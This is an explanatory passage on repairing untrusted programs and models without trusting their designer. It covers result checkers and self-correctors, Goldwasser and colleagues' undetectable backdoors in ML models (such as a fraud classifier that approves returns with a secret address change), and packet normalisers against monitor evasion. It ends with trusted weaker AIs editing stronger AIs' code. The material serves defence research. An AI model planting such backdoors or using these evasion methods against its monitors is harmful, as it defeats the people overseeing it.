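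These limits apply to every *x*, including the one the designer most wants to corrupt, and they are the same whichever bad inputs the designer chooses. Knowing the method doesn't help the designer, who can't predict which inputs the user will try. In the earlier example, by contrast, the designer could get a flaw past reviewers who catch 95% of flaws by choosing one that they miss.

The calculation assumes that *P* has no memory. If *P* stores *r*, it can subtract *r* from *x* + *r* to recover *x*, and then give a false answer only when *x* is the target. The user can prevent this by sending each number to a fresh copy of *P* and isolating the copies from each other. *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) deals with programs that adapt to earlier questions.

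### Testing that the program is mostly right

If *P* is wrong too often, the majority may be wrong too, so Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld paired the corrector with a tester. The tester picks random numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂ and checks that *P*(*x*₁ + *x*₂) equals *P*(*x*₁) + *P*(*x*₂), as it should for multiplication by a constant. The tester needs no second program for comparison. A program that multiplied by 8 instead of 7 would also pass this check, so another test checks that adding 1 to the input adds *a* to the output.

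A program that is wrong on only a few inputs will usually pass these tests, but the corrector can correct those errors. If the designer makes *P* wrong often enough to defeat the corrector, *P* will almost certainly fail the tests.

The main drawback is that the user must run *P* many times. Five tries take ten runs. To multiply two whole numbers, the user splits each at random into two parts and combines the four smaller products. Warmbrand gives a version for programs that are wrong on up to one input in 16. To reduce the chance of a wrong answer to one in a million, it needs 166 rounds, or 664 multiplications instead of one. Testing the program to the same level of confidence takes about 50,000 more multiplications, but the user only has to do this once.

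An accidental fault in Intel's Pentium chip shows why ordinary testing isn't enough. The chip sometimes divided incorrectly because five entries were missing from a table. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, puts the rate at one error in 9 billion random double-precision divisions, or one every 75 minutes of continuous dividing. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, proposed building checkers and correctors into hardware and software to guard against such errors during use.

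### Functions that cannot be corrected this way

Self-correction works only if the user can easily calculate *f*(*x*) from the values of *f* at random points, a property called *random self-reducibility*. Operations with this property include multiplying matrices or polynomials over finite number systems and raising a number to a power mod *p*.

This kind of repair doesn't work on a login program. The program's answers to a million random passwords don't help determine whether "tulip" is Alice's password, so the only way to find out is to enter "tulip" itself. A master password hidden in the program would therefore survive the repair.

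Many harder problems probably lack the property too. In *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, Feigenbaum and Fortnow studied the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. They proved that these problems are not random-self-reducible, at least when the user must choose all the questions before seeing any answers, unless a certain hierarchy of problem classes has only three levels. Most researchers believe that hierarchy is infinite.

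### Models with backdoors that nobody can find

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the idea to machine-learning models. In one of their examples, the US tax authority buys a model that flags fraudulent tax returns. The model is 90% accurate, but its supplier has built it to approve any return once the filer makes a small secret change, perhaps from "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St.", and sells the secret to tax evaders. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that some backdoors are infeasible to detect even with full access to the model, which is why it matters whether a backdoor can be removed without being found.

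Many models can be equally accurate, and a supplier that plants a backdoor chooses a harmful one among them. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require a repair to give essentially the same result whichever accurate model the supplier delivers. Fischer's random rule for the Oracle similarly took the choice away from the designer.

The user can check the model's accuracy on a sample of cases with known answers, but also has to assume that the true answers follow a simple pattern, which is often impossible to check. The repairs require only the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs, not access to the model's code.

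One repair works on models that use *n* yes-or-no facts to give a yes-or-no answer. Any such model is equivalent to a weighted sum of *parities*, each of which records whether an odd or even number of facts in some group are true. Suppose the true answers are close to a sum in which every parity has a large weight. A known algorithm can find those parities by querying the supplier's model. It finds the same parities from every sufficiently accurate model, so the supplier can't influence which ones it finds. The user then estimates their weights from labelled data (cases with known answers) and builds a new model from the parities and weights.

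This repair loses little accuracy, but the supplied model has to be extremely accurate. Suppose the true answers come from a decision tree that checks at most four of 16 facts for each input. The supplied model must then be wrong on no more than about one input in 9,200. With enough labelled data, the theorem limits the new model's error rate to just over four times that, or about one in 2,300.

Repair is useful only if it is faster than training a new model. For trees that reach an answer after at most log *n* questions (using logarithms to base 2), where *n* is the number of facts, a known training method takes time that grows roughly as *n*^(log *n*), which is about 10³⁰ when *n* is 1,024. Computer scientists conjecture that no training method can reduce this to a fixed power of *n*. The repair takes time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*, because the user can choose which questions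 to ask the supplier's model.

For models that predict numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues repair one prediction at a time. Suppose the true value is close to a linear function of *n* quantities. To predict the value at a point *x*\*, the user chooses two random points on a line through *x*\*, gets the model's predictions there, fits a straight line to them, and reads off its value at *x*\*. The user repeats this with other lines through *x*\* and takes the median result. Each chosen point, considered alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted region, so corrupting the predictions around *x*\* doesn't help the supplier. It would help against *randomised smoothing*, an existing defence that uses only the model's predictions at points close to *x*\*.

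The linear repair needs no labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with *n*. But it loses a lot of precision. With many inputs, random points tend to lie far from *x*\* and close to each other, so a small error in either prediction tilts the line considerably. The theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of 20*n*. If a model with 100 inputs predicts most house prices to within $100, the theorem guarantees repaired predictions only to within $200,000. The supplier may still be able to control where a prediction falls within its margin of error.

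If the noise in the true values is random and the user has some labelled data, a better method reduces the growth to roughly *n*^0.9. It also prevents the supplier from pushing predictions up or down on average.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the linear method to polynomials of degree up to *d*, which can include squares and products of the quantities. The user then needs *d* + 1 points on each line. For a polynomial of degree 2 in 100 quantities, the theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of about four billion. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for a closely related task, the growth factor must rise exponentially with *d*.

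The theorems hold against a supplier who knows the method, because they cover every sufficiently accurate model. But they assume the supplier controls only the model. If an untrusted AI also provided the labelled data, it could put the backdoor's wrong answers in that data.

They also assume that inputs are spread evenly over all possibilities, which is not true of tax returns, photographs or text. Some assumption is necessary, because an earlier result implies that a repair that works for all kinds of data must take at least as many resources as training a new model. Some functions also have no pattern, so the answers on some inputs can't be used to predict the rest. Christiano and three colleagues obtained a similar negative result in 2024 for defenders who can see the model's code.

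Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask whether repair is possible for patterns that are common in real data. Their theorems are far from covering a language model.

### Rewriting network traffic

A mechanical editor can work without special algebra if a public standard shows which details of an artifact are safe to change. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, applied this approach to packets of internet traffic.

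Many organisations monitor incoming packets for signs of attack. An attacker can make the data ambiguous by sending two versions of it. In one example, the packets contain two alternatives for each letter of a word, spelling "root" and "nice". Each packet carries a counter that limits how many more steps it can travel. The attacker sets some counters low so that those packets pass the monitor but expire before reaching their destination. The monitor can't determine whether the receiving computer got "root", "nice" or a mixture such as "rice". Native Client's designers faced a similar problem when one string of bytes could be read as two programs.

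Handley and colleagues' solution is a *normaliser*, a device that rewrites packets before they reach the monitor so that only one reading is possible. If a later packet contradicts an earlier one, the normaliser can replace the later data with the original. It also raises low counters, reassembles fragmented messages, and clears fields that should be empty.

Handley and colleagues went through the packet formats field by field to find the ambiguities. They identified 73 possible rewrites, and their program, norm, performed 54 of them. They recommend making every rewrite that is known to be correct, even if no known attack exploits the ambiguity, because this can stop attacks that nobody has thought of.

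Most of the packets a normaliser changes are therefore harmless. In a test on 100,000 recorded packets, mostly ordinary traffic, norm made 112,308 changes. It processed about 101,000 packets a second on a PC that cost less than $1,000. Handley and colleagues concluded that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a connection of 100 megabits a second in each direction.

They also worked out which legitimate uses the rewrites would break:

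- *Tracing routes.* The diagnostic tool traceroute sends packets with low counters on purpose, to see where they expire. Raising the counters stops it from working.
- *Finding the right packet size.* Computers can mark packets "don't fragment" to discover how large a packet a route can carry. Clearing the mark disables this.
- *Fast long-distance connections.* Two computers can agree at the start of a connection to send more data before waiting for a reply. A normaliser that restarts later can't find out what they agreed. To avoid ambiguity, it has to keep permanent records or forbid such agreements, which makes some connections much slower.

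Handley and colleagues leave it to each site to decide which losses to accept.

The normaliser's designers assumed that attackers would know the monitor's source code and try to evade it. Attackers can also target the normaliser, for instance by filling its memory with fragments that never form a complete packet. When memory runs short, the normaliser can discard traffic instead of letting ambiguous packets through, but some legitimate users may then lose their connections. If an attacker controls the computers at both ends, they can still exchange hidden messages in ways a normaliser can do little to stop.

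### Editors who have to understand

The normaliser can't resolve the ambiguity that arises when a sender marks a letter as urgent. If the text is "robot" and the "b" is marked, some programs receive "robot" and others "root", depending on their settings. Both readings are valid, so the normaliser would need to know the receiving program's settings to choose between them.

Editing ordinary programs raises the same difficulty much more often. A tool can erase a message hidden in the login program's variable names by renaming every variable, without understanding the program. But if the rewrite leaves the program's answers unchanged, the master password still works. To remove it, an editor has to change what the program does, and so must know which behaviour the user wants.

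An editor who knows less than the designer may remove something useful. Suppose a login program avoids the timing leak by comparing every letter of a password even after a mismatch. An editor who has never heard of such leaks may delete the extra comparisons as wasted work. The edited program is shorter and gives the same answers, but it now has the leak.

The editor may also leave something harmful in place because it looks normal. A formula that generates session numbers only the designer can predict may look like any other random number generator. An editor has as much trouble noticing this as other human readers do, and must also decide what to do about it.

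Deleting everything the editor can't follow would be safer, but could remove much of what made the stronger designer useful. A designer who expects this can also tie a concealed function to a feature the user wants, so that deleting the function breaks the feature. The editor could instead rewrite the suspicious part, but an editor who could rewrite every part wouldn't need the designer. Researchers have tested a compromise in which a weaker, trusted AI edits a stronger one's code, giving up some usefulness for safety.
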